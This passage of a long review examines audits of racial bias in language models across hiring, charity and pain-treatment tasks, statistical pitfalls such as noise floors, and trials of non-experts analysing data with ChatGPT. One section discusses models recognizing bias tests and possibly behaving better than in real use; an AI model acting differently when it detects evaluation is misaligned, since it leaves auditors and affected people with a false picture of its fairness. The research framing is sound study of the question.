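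Even with the data fixed, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. Morla and colleagues describe a mistake from an earlier draft of their own paper. They had measured the distance between the highest and lowest scores among six groups, then compared it with the difference between two runs of the same request. The six-group figure was about 2.4 times larger, and they took this as evidence of bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than any two random numbers. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected distances are 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations:

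2.53 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 2.25

Almost all of the apparent bias would therefore have appeared even if the model had treated the six groups identically. A different test, which checked whether the same groups kept scoring higher or lower across profiles, found small differences in 4 of 34 combinations of model, area and prompt, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers caution that they identified the lowest group only after seeing the results.

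Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points below White ones. Their schedule for assigning names had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points. Audits are designed to prevent this kind of mismatch, but other published ones may still contain it.

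### Whether models recognize a test

A model that detects a bias test may behave better than it would in real use. Lukk suggests this as one explanation for the equal payments in the open tests. Models may also have learned to respond carefully to prompts that look like published bias tests, or they may just be applying the principle that claimants with the same need deserve the same amount.

Vohra and Ravikiran also compared rankings of four identical applications with names from different racial groups with rankings in which all four names came from the same group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In the disguised rankings, the quality of the applications varied too. The researchers later showed each model the request it had received, in a new session, and asked what the request was for, first with a list of possible answers and then as an open question.

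| What differed among the four applications | Tied | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with no racial difference | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models ranked candidates as tied when their applications were identical except for race, and did the same when the only difference was a hobby. These ties show no preference, but they don't establish that a model treats racial groups equally when the applications differ in other ways. They also aren't evidence that a model is hiding a bias, because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were equally good. The models called both kinds of comparison a bias test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing identical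 text.

Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claimants differed in why they needed help. But why someone needs help is relevant to how much they should get. A hobby is a better comparison because, like race, it shouldn't affect the decision.

Models called 74% of the rankings with no racial difference a bias test when they chose from a list of answers that included that option, but only 5% when they had to describe the purpose themselves. Researchers who used only the list would have concluded that the disguise had failed.

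Models seem less likely to recognize an audit as a bias test when it shows them one application at a time. No model used its own words to describe a single application as a bias test, although some chose that answer from the list. The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues used this format, so test recognition is a less likely explanation for its results.

### Different cues for the same group

The choice of cue may matter more than the format. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four kinds of cue: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and a stated race. They expanded a set of questions from Kearney and colleagues into 14,440 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They combined these with the cues to produce 14.8 million prompts for three models: Llama 3.1 8B,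 OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each request, the researchers measured how far the cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts across requests. A correlation of 1 means two cues moved the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns were unrelated. Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while different cues for the same group correlated at about 0.66. Dialect correlated least with the other cues, at about 0.49. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled did.

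A correlation ignores any constant difference, so the 0.98 figure does not show that the models treated the groups equally. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the shifts for Black and White users would still correlate perfectly. Both versions of the name cue also added a line to the prompt stating the user's name, and that line could change the answers by itself.

A more direct measure is the average answer for Black users divided by the average for White users. Tonneau and colleagues calculated this ratio for each cue in nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also classified each result as favouring Black users, favouring White users or showing no gap. The result from a single cue differed from the most common classification in 23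 of 71 cases (32.4%).

A single-cue audit also counts as disagreeing with the majority if it finds no gap when most cues show one, so the share that get the direction backwards could be less than a third. The majority may not be right either. Three of the eight cue sets were lists of names that produced almost identical results, so names had extra weight in determining the majority. Many of the gaps were also small. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations for Black users were between 0.1% lower and 1.8% higher than those for White users. With millions of prompts, even differences that small can count as conflicting results.

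Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using seven models, only one of which was also in the other study. They tested six cues to a user's identity on 24 combinations of a task and either race, gender or age. When a name appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, only one combination showed a significant difference between groups. Twenty did when users stated their own identity, and nine did with real earlier conversations. An auditor using a single cue could therefore have found bias in almost none of the combinations or in most of them, depending on the cue.

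Weeber and colleagues found that answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 across cues, much higher than the 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while the second is only for the changes that the cues produced.

### Where the explanation falls short

Test design can't explain all the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave all their models the same test, so the reversal they found between an older model and several newer ones must come mostly from differences between the models.

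Some biases also persist when the format changes. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from invented résumés for jobs in Singapore but kept details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies. Eighteen models scored each résumé separately and also compared it with a version that left these details out. In both formats, résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian candidates generally ranked lowest. Hobbies and activities can be relevant to a job, but none of the advertisements required a particular language. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way.

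Names may also be too weak a cue to support a finding of equal treatment. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to infer each user's race. With first names from the database that supplied names for the charity and hiring studies, GPT-5.2 identified only 8.6% of the intended Black users as Black, and Llama identified 4.7%. The charity and hiring studies used full names, such as Latoya Washington, which give more information. Morla and colleagues report that a check of their full names recovered the intended race almost perfectly. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run such a check, so it is unclear how much of their null result reflects equal treatment rather than names that the models didn't connect with race.

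A model can respond to a cue without identifying anyone's race. OLMo 2 never inferred from AAVE that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the request was in AAVE. A null result for names therefore provides no evidence about dialect, where earlier experiments found much larger gaps. It also can't rule out gaps too small for the test to detect, and a small gap can affect many people when a model screens millions of applications.

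### What a sound audit would contain

An audit should test the decision that the model will actually make. An employer who ranks applicants by score should audit the scores and the resulting rankings, using the same instructions and reasoning settings as in the actual ranking. A second format is still worth testing because staff may later use the model differently.

The cues should match what real applications contain. For a hiring system, these include names, languages, affiliations and the applicant's own writing. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately and checking what else it changes, such as the length or reading level of the text. Auditors should also ask the model, in a separate session, which group each cue suggests. If it can't identify the group, a null result for that cue is weak evidence of fairness towards the group, although the cue may still affect decisions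 in other ways.

When a model compares candidates, the auditor should rotate their order, allow ties and vary the candidates' quality. Applications must be equally strong across groups, including in any smaller sample used for a side test. In some comparisons, the candidates should differ only in a hobby, to show how the model responds to irrelevant details in general. Other comparisons should contain a gap the auditor has planted, to show whether the analysis can find a bias of the size that matters.

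Auditors have to decide in advance how large a gap matters and state it in terms of outcomes. A gap of one percentage point in the interview rate means one lost interview per hundred applications, whereas a margin of 0.067 ranking positions means little to an applicant. Suppose a model's yes-or-no answer differs in 7% of pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. If there is no racial gap, an auditor would need about 6,000 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of one percentage point. Those pairs should come from many different résumés, including plenty from borderline candidates, because repeating twelve profiles thousands of times would reveal little about how the model treats other applicants.

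## What tests of medical advice show

Medicine is useful for comparing these views because researchers already know that doctors in the United States undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients' pain. A model that had learned this pattern would give Black patients lower pain ratings and fewer painkillers, while a model whose post-training had overcorrected would do the opposite.

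### How people judge pain

*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-room study in which 74% of White patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 57% of Black patients who reported similar pain. It also cites a study in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

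To find out why, Hoffman and colleagues tested 222 White medical students and residents (doctors in training). Each trainee rated the pain of one Black and one White patient from 0 to 10, recommended treatment, and judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The false statement they accepted most often was that Black people have thicker skin, which 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted.

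Trainees who accepted more of the false statements than average rated the Black patient's pain about 0.45 points lower than the White patient's, and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Trainees who accepted fewer of them rated the Black patient's pain about 0.48 points higher than the White patient's and showed no racial gap in treatment. These differences in pain ratings roughly cancelled out, so the average ratings showed no significant bias.

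People may also treat race partly as a sign of social status. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that White and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. Their later experiments traced this assumption to beliefs about status and hardship rather than race itself.

### What earlier models did

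Q-Pain, released in 2021, is a set of written pain cases in which auditors can fill in the patient's race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that Q-Pain's creators found significant differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients with some combinations of race and gender. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about racial myths in medicine, asking each question five times. Every model repeated some of the myths, though its answers varied between runs. In 2024, Zack and colleagues found that the patients GPT-4 invented for medical cases were stereotyped and did not reflect the real mix of people who have each disease.

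Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the experiment on medical trainees with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, giving the models each trainee's age, sex and year of training. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 accepted 9% and the trainees accepted 12%. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race. Deb and Rodman nevertheless conclude that the models, like people, underestimated Black patients' pain when they accepted false beliefs. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-4, because the main estimate combines people and models. The odds ratio comparing GPT-4's pattern with the trainees' has an interval from near 0 to above 1,300, so GPT-4 could have behaved very differently from the trainees.

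Cameron Young's team gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases, each repeated with every combination of race and sex. Neither characteristic affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

### Emergency care and diagnosis

The largest audit found that patients' backgrounds affected the medical advice models gave. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

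*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a finding that the models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than the reference group. The racial result differs from the pattern of undertreatment by human clinicians. More care can still do harm, because invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be distressing.

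Some newer models still show these effects. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, compared five models on two tasks adapted from Zack and colleagues. In the first, each model generated 100 fictional patients for each of ten diseases, with instructions to match the real racial distribution. No model matched it for any of the diseases. GPT-4.1 came closest and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest off. Part of the error may be due to the lack of variety discussed earlier, since a model that writes one patient at a time can keep producing patients from the most likely group. A medical student who learned from these cases would still get the wrong idea of who has each disease.

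In the second task, the models listed possible diagnoses for ten real emergency cases, with the patient's race changed each time. Xing and Gouliev recorded how high the experts' top three diagnoses ranked in these lists. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant racial differences, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 four and Grok 3 eight. If the researchers compared every pair of the four groups on every case, they ran 60 tests per model. Chance alone would then produce about three significant differences per model, and only Grok 3 would be well above that number.

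Bias in Chinese models also varies with the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to leave ethnic minorities out of invented cases, while Qwen recommended less pain medication for women.

### Answers that change when nothing changes

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can recommend admitting a patient on one run and sending the same patient home on the next. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when the same input is run again.

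In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases through a medical agent ten times each. On average, 8.7% of the agent's decisions changed between two runs of the same case. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid in 40% of its answers about a White patient and 30% of its answers about an otherwise identical Black patient. If an auditor asks about the White patient twice, the answers differ whenever only one recommends the opioid:

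noise floor = (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 48%

If the auditor asks about each patient once, the calculation is:

answers that differ = (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 46%

Changing the patient's race appears to alter fewer answers than repeating the same prompt does, yet the model recommends the opioid to the Black patient ten percentage points less often. A low rate of changed answers is therefore not evidence of fairness, even when it is below the rate for repeated prompts. A high rate is not evidence of bias either, because 48% of paired answers would differ by chance if the model recommended the opioid to each patient 40% of the time.

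Auditors can solve this by counting how many changes go in each direction. In the example, the model gives the opioid only to the White patient in 28 of every 100 pairs and only to the Black patient in 18. Noise alone would split those pairs evenly. With enough cases, McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used on résumés, would detect the imbalance.

Measuring the floor for both patients helps less than one might expect. The floor for the Black patient is 42%, so the average is 45%, only one point below the 46% in the comparison between patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the comparison figure exceeds the average floor by only the square of the gap, which here is 0.1² = 0.01, or one point.

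Random changes are a poor explanation for the main results of the emergency audit by Omar and colleagues, because they push individual answers both ways, and the audit's main results were consistent shifts across many cases.

### Pain treatment in 17 models

Young and Matthews measured the noise floor in two studies of pain treatment. In the first, four open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters assessed six cases, including a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated these details or gave only a name. The researchers compared each answer with the one given for a White man when the case and random seed were the same. A random seed is a number that helps reproduce a model's random choices.

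In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Any audit based on those cases would have found equal treatment because the models were hardly judging the pain. The researchers then replaced the rating with descriptions of the patient's behaviour.

No difference in the main experiment remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest difference in average pain ratings was 0.12 points. The opioid results were much less precise because there were only six cases, and they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, larger than the 17-point gap in painkillers for broken limbs that Hoffman and colleagues cite.

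When race and sex were stated, Google's Gemma 3 gave different decisions on strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs with the same patient and different seeds, which is the noise floor. The decisions differed in 19.3% of pairs when both the patient and the seed changed. The patient's identity therefore made little difference to how often the decision changed, although the earlier example shows why this can't establish equal treatment.

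When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White men's names used. On average, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

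The second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 24 configurations assessed the original six cases, and 17 also assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study, and every difference in pain ratings was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point.

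A margin of one point is loose, since the trainees who accepted more false beliefs underrated the Black patient's pain by less than half a point. But for the Q-Pain cases, 237 of the 238 differences were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, which is strong evidence against a gap as large as the trainees', at least on these cases.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, and all were within about 16. But 9 of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other group could have been offered one much more often. The expert also recommended a low dose of the opioid in all 50 cases, so the test can't show whether models refuse opioids to patients who shouldn't get them.

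The choice of model and settings affected the results much more than the patient's identity did. The table shows selected results, averaged over the Q-Pain cases, for the same reference patient, a White man whose race was stated.

| Model and settings | Pain rating | Offered an opioid | Recommended the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed local copy | 7.51 | 74% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, hosted copy | 7.51 | 76% | 31% |
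| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 97% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 7.96 | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | 7.65 | 97% | 36% |
| gpt-oss 120B, high reasoning effort | 8.06 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 95% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 99% | 93% |

The rate of high-dose recommendations ranged from 6% to 93%. Even the hosted and local copies of Gemma 3 differed by 25 percentage points, although they share the same underlying parameters. The local copy stored its parameters less precisely, and the two ran on different software with different prompt templates, so the cause can't be identified from this study. A hospital that audited the hosted copy but installed the local one would not know how its own system treats patients.

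### Why the newer results differ

The newer pain study found no penalty for Black patients even under a less strict statistical correction. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each set of results, six differences remained statistically significant, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The stricter correction across the whole study therefore removed only signs of favour towards Black patients.

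Better models are a more plausible explanation. GPT-3 showed significant gaps on Q-Pain, and current models show no consistent penalty on cases from the same collection. Size can't be the whole reason, because one current model has only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate the kind of post-training that current assistants receive. However, Young and Matthews did not compare models before and after post-training, or rerun GPT-3 with their own prompts and statistics. The GPT-5 retest also suggests that newer models are no less biased on some medical tasks.

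The pain study found no penalty even when it stated the patient's race, so weaker racial cues explain little of that result. Its results for names deserve less weight because the Q-Pain cases used first names alone, which Tonneau and colleagues found that models seldom linked to Black users.

The remaining disagreement may come mostly from differences in the tasks and the kinds of patients compared. Some of the clearest gaps in the emergency audit involved income, which the pain study did not vary. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to make harmful changes to patients' priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no significant racial gap in triage when only names changed. These results are consistent with a bias that responds more to signs of low status than to race,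 as Trawalter and colleagues found in people.

In the two largest of these audits, where a stated race affected advice, the clearest shifts were towards more care for Black patients. This resembles the small preference for minority applicants in several hiring audits, and post-training could have caused both. Dialect produced the largest racial gaps in the earlier experiments, but the pain study used only short notes in standard English, so its results may not apply to a patient who describes the pain in AAVE.

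## The case for letting non-experts analyse data with AI

Researchers who knew how to test for a gap ran all the audits described so far. Most people who need an analysis do not know how, and they have no analyst to ask. Without AI, the manager in the housing office would probably read off a few averages or do no analysis at all. Supporters of AI-assisted analysis say it should be compared with these alternatives. They argue that an AI analyst may make more mistakes than a statistician and still be a great improvement on what most people have now.

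In schools, the alternatives to AI-assisted analysis can be limited. Ochoa, Huang and Shao (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, point out that most educators lack the skills to clean a dataset, which has to happen before any analysis. Schools usually give them a dashboard instead, with charts that a specialist chose in advance, so teachers can't get answers to questions the specialist did not expect.

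### The Boston Consulting Group trial

The main experimental evidence comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, randomly divided 986 of the firm's consultants into two groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and had a short training in how to prompt it. The other had an equally short training in Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and worked without AI. Each consultant received two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

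- Coding: write Python code to clean and merge two sales datasets, then find the top five customers.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in a flawed AI-written plan of analysis, interpret charts and work out probabilities.
- Prediction: use past international football results to measure how predictable each match was, as a guide for an investor.

The researchers also had 44 of the firm's data scientists work without AI, and used their average score as a benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points below this benchmark the consultants scored. The last two columns split the gain from ChatGPT by how much coding the consultants had done before.

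| Task | Shortfall without ChatGPT | Shortfall with ChatGPT | Gain | Gain, never coded | Gain, competent coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 | 55 | 51 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 | 31 | 16 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 | 9 | 27 |

The usual figure for the prediction gain, 18 points, comes from an analysis that adjusts for the consultants' backgrounds. ChatGPT users also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner.

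The group without ChatGPT shows what "a poor analysis or none" means in practice. They were capable people with a search engine and an hour and a half, but BCG, which published an account of the trial, reports that they often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first columns. Consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the benchmark with ChatGPT and 29% without it.

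The results of the prediction task are less encouraging. It was the most open-ended of the three, because consultants had to decide what "predictable" meant and how to measure it. The 9-point gain among those who had never coded could easily be due to chance. According to BCG, ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong when someone pasted in the whole task, and it misled some users. The housing manager's question about why Black tenants wait longer is more like this task than the coding one.

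### How much of the work was joint

BCG's data scientists designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer on its own. The consultants could not do the tasks well alone either, so their gains suggest that consultants and ChatGPT together did better than either could alone.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because no group submitted ChatGPT's unaided work for comparison. The coding score also gave credit for each of ten steps, so ChatGPT could have earned a high score without much help by completing most of them, even if its final answer was wrong.

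Wiles and colleagues had planned to score the coding task as right or wrong, but they switched to counting steps because only five consultants, all ChatGPT users, named the correct five customers. The other 162 of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted coding work would have given their employer a wrong list. The time limit may explain part of this, and an expert can sometimes fix a nearly correct analysis quickly, but a non-expert with no colleague to ask would have sent the wrong list.

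The consultants also had advantages that most non-experts lack. The coding instructions specified how to treat missing, duplicate and junk entries, so they only had to write the code. Many already cleaned data with Excel or similar tools, and BCG stresses that they knew what a correct result should look like.

The data do not establish the researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT users performed as well as data scientists at coding. ChatGPT users averaged 14 points below the benchmark, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 points below to 2 above. The data scientists also worked without AI, which few would do today.

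One result in the statistics task supports letting non-experts use AI to check AI. ChatGPT users scored 39 points higher than the group without ChatGPT at finding mistakes in the flawed plan, their largest gain on any part of the task. However, participants had instructions to look for mistakes, which someone reading an ordinary report would not have.

### Dropouts, learning and trust

Of the 986 consultants, 573 began and 487 submitted both tasks, so about half dropped out. Dropouts can bias a trial if one group loses more of its weak performers than the other, but the two groups lost similar shares. The researchers also calculated that the gains would still be at least 47, 19 and 16 points even if the extra ChatGPT users who finished had been the best in their group. The dropouts are a bigger problem for generalising the results, which describe volunteers at an elite firm who stayed to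 the end.

Afterwards, both groups answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer strength only while it is on. Few people would learn much statistics in three hours, and nobody had told the consultants to expect a test, but doing an analysis with AI still did not prepare them to judge the next analysis.

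Using ChatGPT also made them worse at predicting its mistakes. In one question, participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to pick out the cities with even-numbered populations from a list, which it almost never did correctly. On this and three other tasks that GPT-4 usually failed, ChatGPT users put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. They were also 6 points more confident about a crossword task that it could do, so their trust seems to have risen in general.

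Employees of BCG and OpenAI were among the authors, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT. It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers registered their plan in advance and reported the unflattering results.

### Novices with educational data

Ochoa and colleagues wanted to know whether administrators, teachers and students could analyse educational data with GPT-4. Their 39 participants were all graduate students in educational technology, though three also taught in schools. Based on a screening test, 11 were classed as novices, 15 as intermediate and 13 as experts. Each then tried three tasks in under an hour. The easiest was to find struggling pupils in a table of test scores, and the hardest was to map how students interacted in an online reading exercise.

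Novices scored 21.4 out of 30 on average and experts 24.2. The difference was not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. A more sensitive analysis of the separate tasks found that experts scored 1.3 points higher out of 10. On the hardest task, the paper reports averages of 5.4 for novices and 9.0 for both other groups. These do not fit its overall average of about 7, so the true difference may be smaller.

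Novices also varied a lot, which the averages don't show. Four of the 11 belonged to a cluster of participants who averaged about 9 on every task, while another four belonged to a cluster whose scores fell from 9 on the easy task to 2 on the hard one. A school that gave its teachers ChatGPT would not know in advance which pattern each teacher would follow.

Participants who more often checked and evaluated ChatGPT's results scored higher, while technical vocabulary in their prompts made no detectable difference. This is a correlation, and careful people may do better for other reasons. But checking may help people notice problems in the data. Participants scored about as low on the medium task as on the hardest one, even though the medium task's data contained simple typing errors that were easy to fix once noticed.

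The study had no group without AI because the researchers assumed novices could not do the tasks without it. They concluded that the novices' results were good but the tools were not ready for independent use, since a real analysis has to be right every time.

### Training in causal reasoning

A short course might teach non-experts to question what a model gives them. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one at Bocconi University in Italy in November 2025. The trial assigned 1,053 first-year students to four groups, which received ChatGPT with GPT-4o, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training was a game that taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and state what would show it to be false.

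The students then had 45 minutes to recommend, in up to 180 words, how the university shop could attract more alumni. The task had no dataset, so the trial is only indirect evidence about data analysis. ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1. Training did not raise grades, with or without ChatGPT.

Training did lead students to state more often what would prove an idea wrong, an increase of about 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was no smaller among students who also had ChatGPT. Graders gave lower marks to answers with more of this reasoning because their marking scheme rewarded conventional recommendations. In data analysis, the same habit could prevent a false finding, for example by prompting the housing manager to compare angry and calm messages within each racial group. The trial did not test whether trained students would think of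 such a check or notice an error in an analysis.

The researchers assigned 13 whole classes to groups, so one unusually strong class could shift a group's average. OpenAI staff were again among the authors. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says students were not simply handing the assignment to ChatGPT. In the paper, the researchers are more cautious and say they cannot tell whether students gained knowledge or just obtained better text.

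### What AI analysts can do in late 2026

All three trials used models that are now old. Current models are far better, particularly at answering single questions about a dataset. Hex, which makes analytics software, wrote in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 came close to the maximum score on Hex's own test of difficult one-question analyses. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a public test of database questions, the best score has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. That score is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because an audit found errors in 62.8% of the answer queries that the test's creators had released.

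Longer tasks are still hard for AI models. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and records spread over 235 tables. Models had to find the relevant tables, analyse them and act, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or forecasting costs. The simulation scored each action by its consequences. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, fully solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks and averaged 59.5 points out of 100.

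Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong goal. In one task, they had to forecast a payment that depended on the city's minimum-pay rule for couriers. A forecast that repeated April's figure of $1.44 million would have missed May's by $1.41 million. Real company data may be even harder to analyse, because Tomitsuka and colleagues left out the outdated and contradictory tables that most companies accumulate.

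The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 came out after those tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares it with rivals on three tests close to this kind of work. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model has to plan a scientific investigation, carry it out and check its own work, according to the AI company Vellum. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis (2026), covers long office tasks.

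| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |

Fable 5.2 would probably beat 34.8% on the delivery company's data as well. Older models' low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data-science tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of them. Fable 5.2 now scores 89.3% on a general test of operating a computer, so this part of the work is probably less of an obstacle than it was.

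Correct calculations do not guarantee correct conclusions. *NIBench* (2026) had models judge whether brain-scan data supported particular scientific claims. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each right 73.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were mostly too cautious, while Claude's tended to be not cautious enough. In two cases the researchers examined closely, the models obtained reproducible numbers but misjudged how strong the evidence was. On one of the three research questions, access to the data lowered Claude's accuracy from 75.0% to 66.7%.

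### Whether accuracy can replace checking

People use calculators without checking the arithmetic, and a manager who hires a statistician rarely checks the regression. Supporters of AI analysis can argue that the same will hold for AI analysts once they are accurate enough. How accurate that is depends on the stakes. Acting on an unchecked analysis is better than doing nothing if:

chance it is right × benefit if right > chance it is wrong × harm if wrong

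To do more good than harm, an analysis has to be right more than half the time if a wrong finding does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong finding does nine times as much harm, the analysis has to be right more than 90% of the time. A teacher choosing which topic to revise can accept many more errors than a city deciding whose repairs to delay.

The housing manager's task involves one table with 2,000 rows, so it is much closer to the short questions that models now handle well than to a task with 235 linked tables. The model's code and averages would probably be correct. Checking every line of code for a task like this may soon be a waste of time, if it isn't already.

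Other errors depend on facts that are not in the file. For example, the recorded waiting time might end when a worker knocks, even if nobody is home and the repair never happens. A more capable model could not detect this from the numbers, but it could prompt the manager to explain how waiting time is recorded, which requires no knowledge of statistics. Ochoa and colleagues expect this division of labour, in which the model supplies technical skill and the user supplies knowledge of the subject.

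Knowing the subject helps less in judging how much the evidence proves, and strong models still made mistakes about this in the brain-scan tests. The housing manager knows what counts as a repair, but may not see that faulty labels could produce a link between tone and delay. A model that is right 95% of the time also doesn't show the manager which 5% of its reports are wrong, and the BCG trial suggests that using the tool makes people trust it more. Higher accuracy means fewer analyses need correcting, but the manager still needs a way to find the wrong ones.

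## The case that non-experts cannot check what the AI gives them

Some researchers doubt that non-experts can tell wrong analyses from right ones. An AI analyst's mistakes seldom crash the program or produce absurd numbers, so a wrong report can read like a correct one. The experiments on whether people notice such mistakes are small and mostly used older models, but they give this view considerable support.

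### Errors in an eye-clinic analysis

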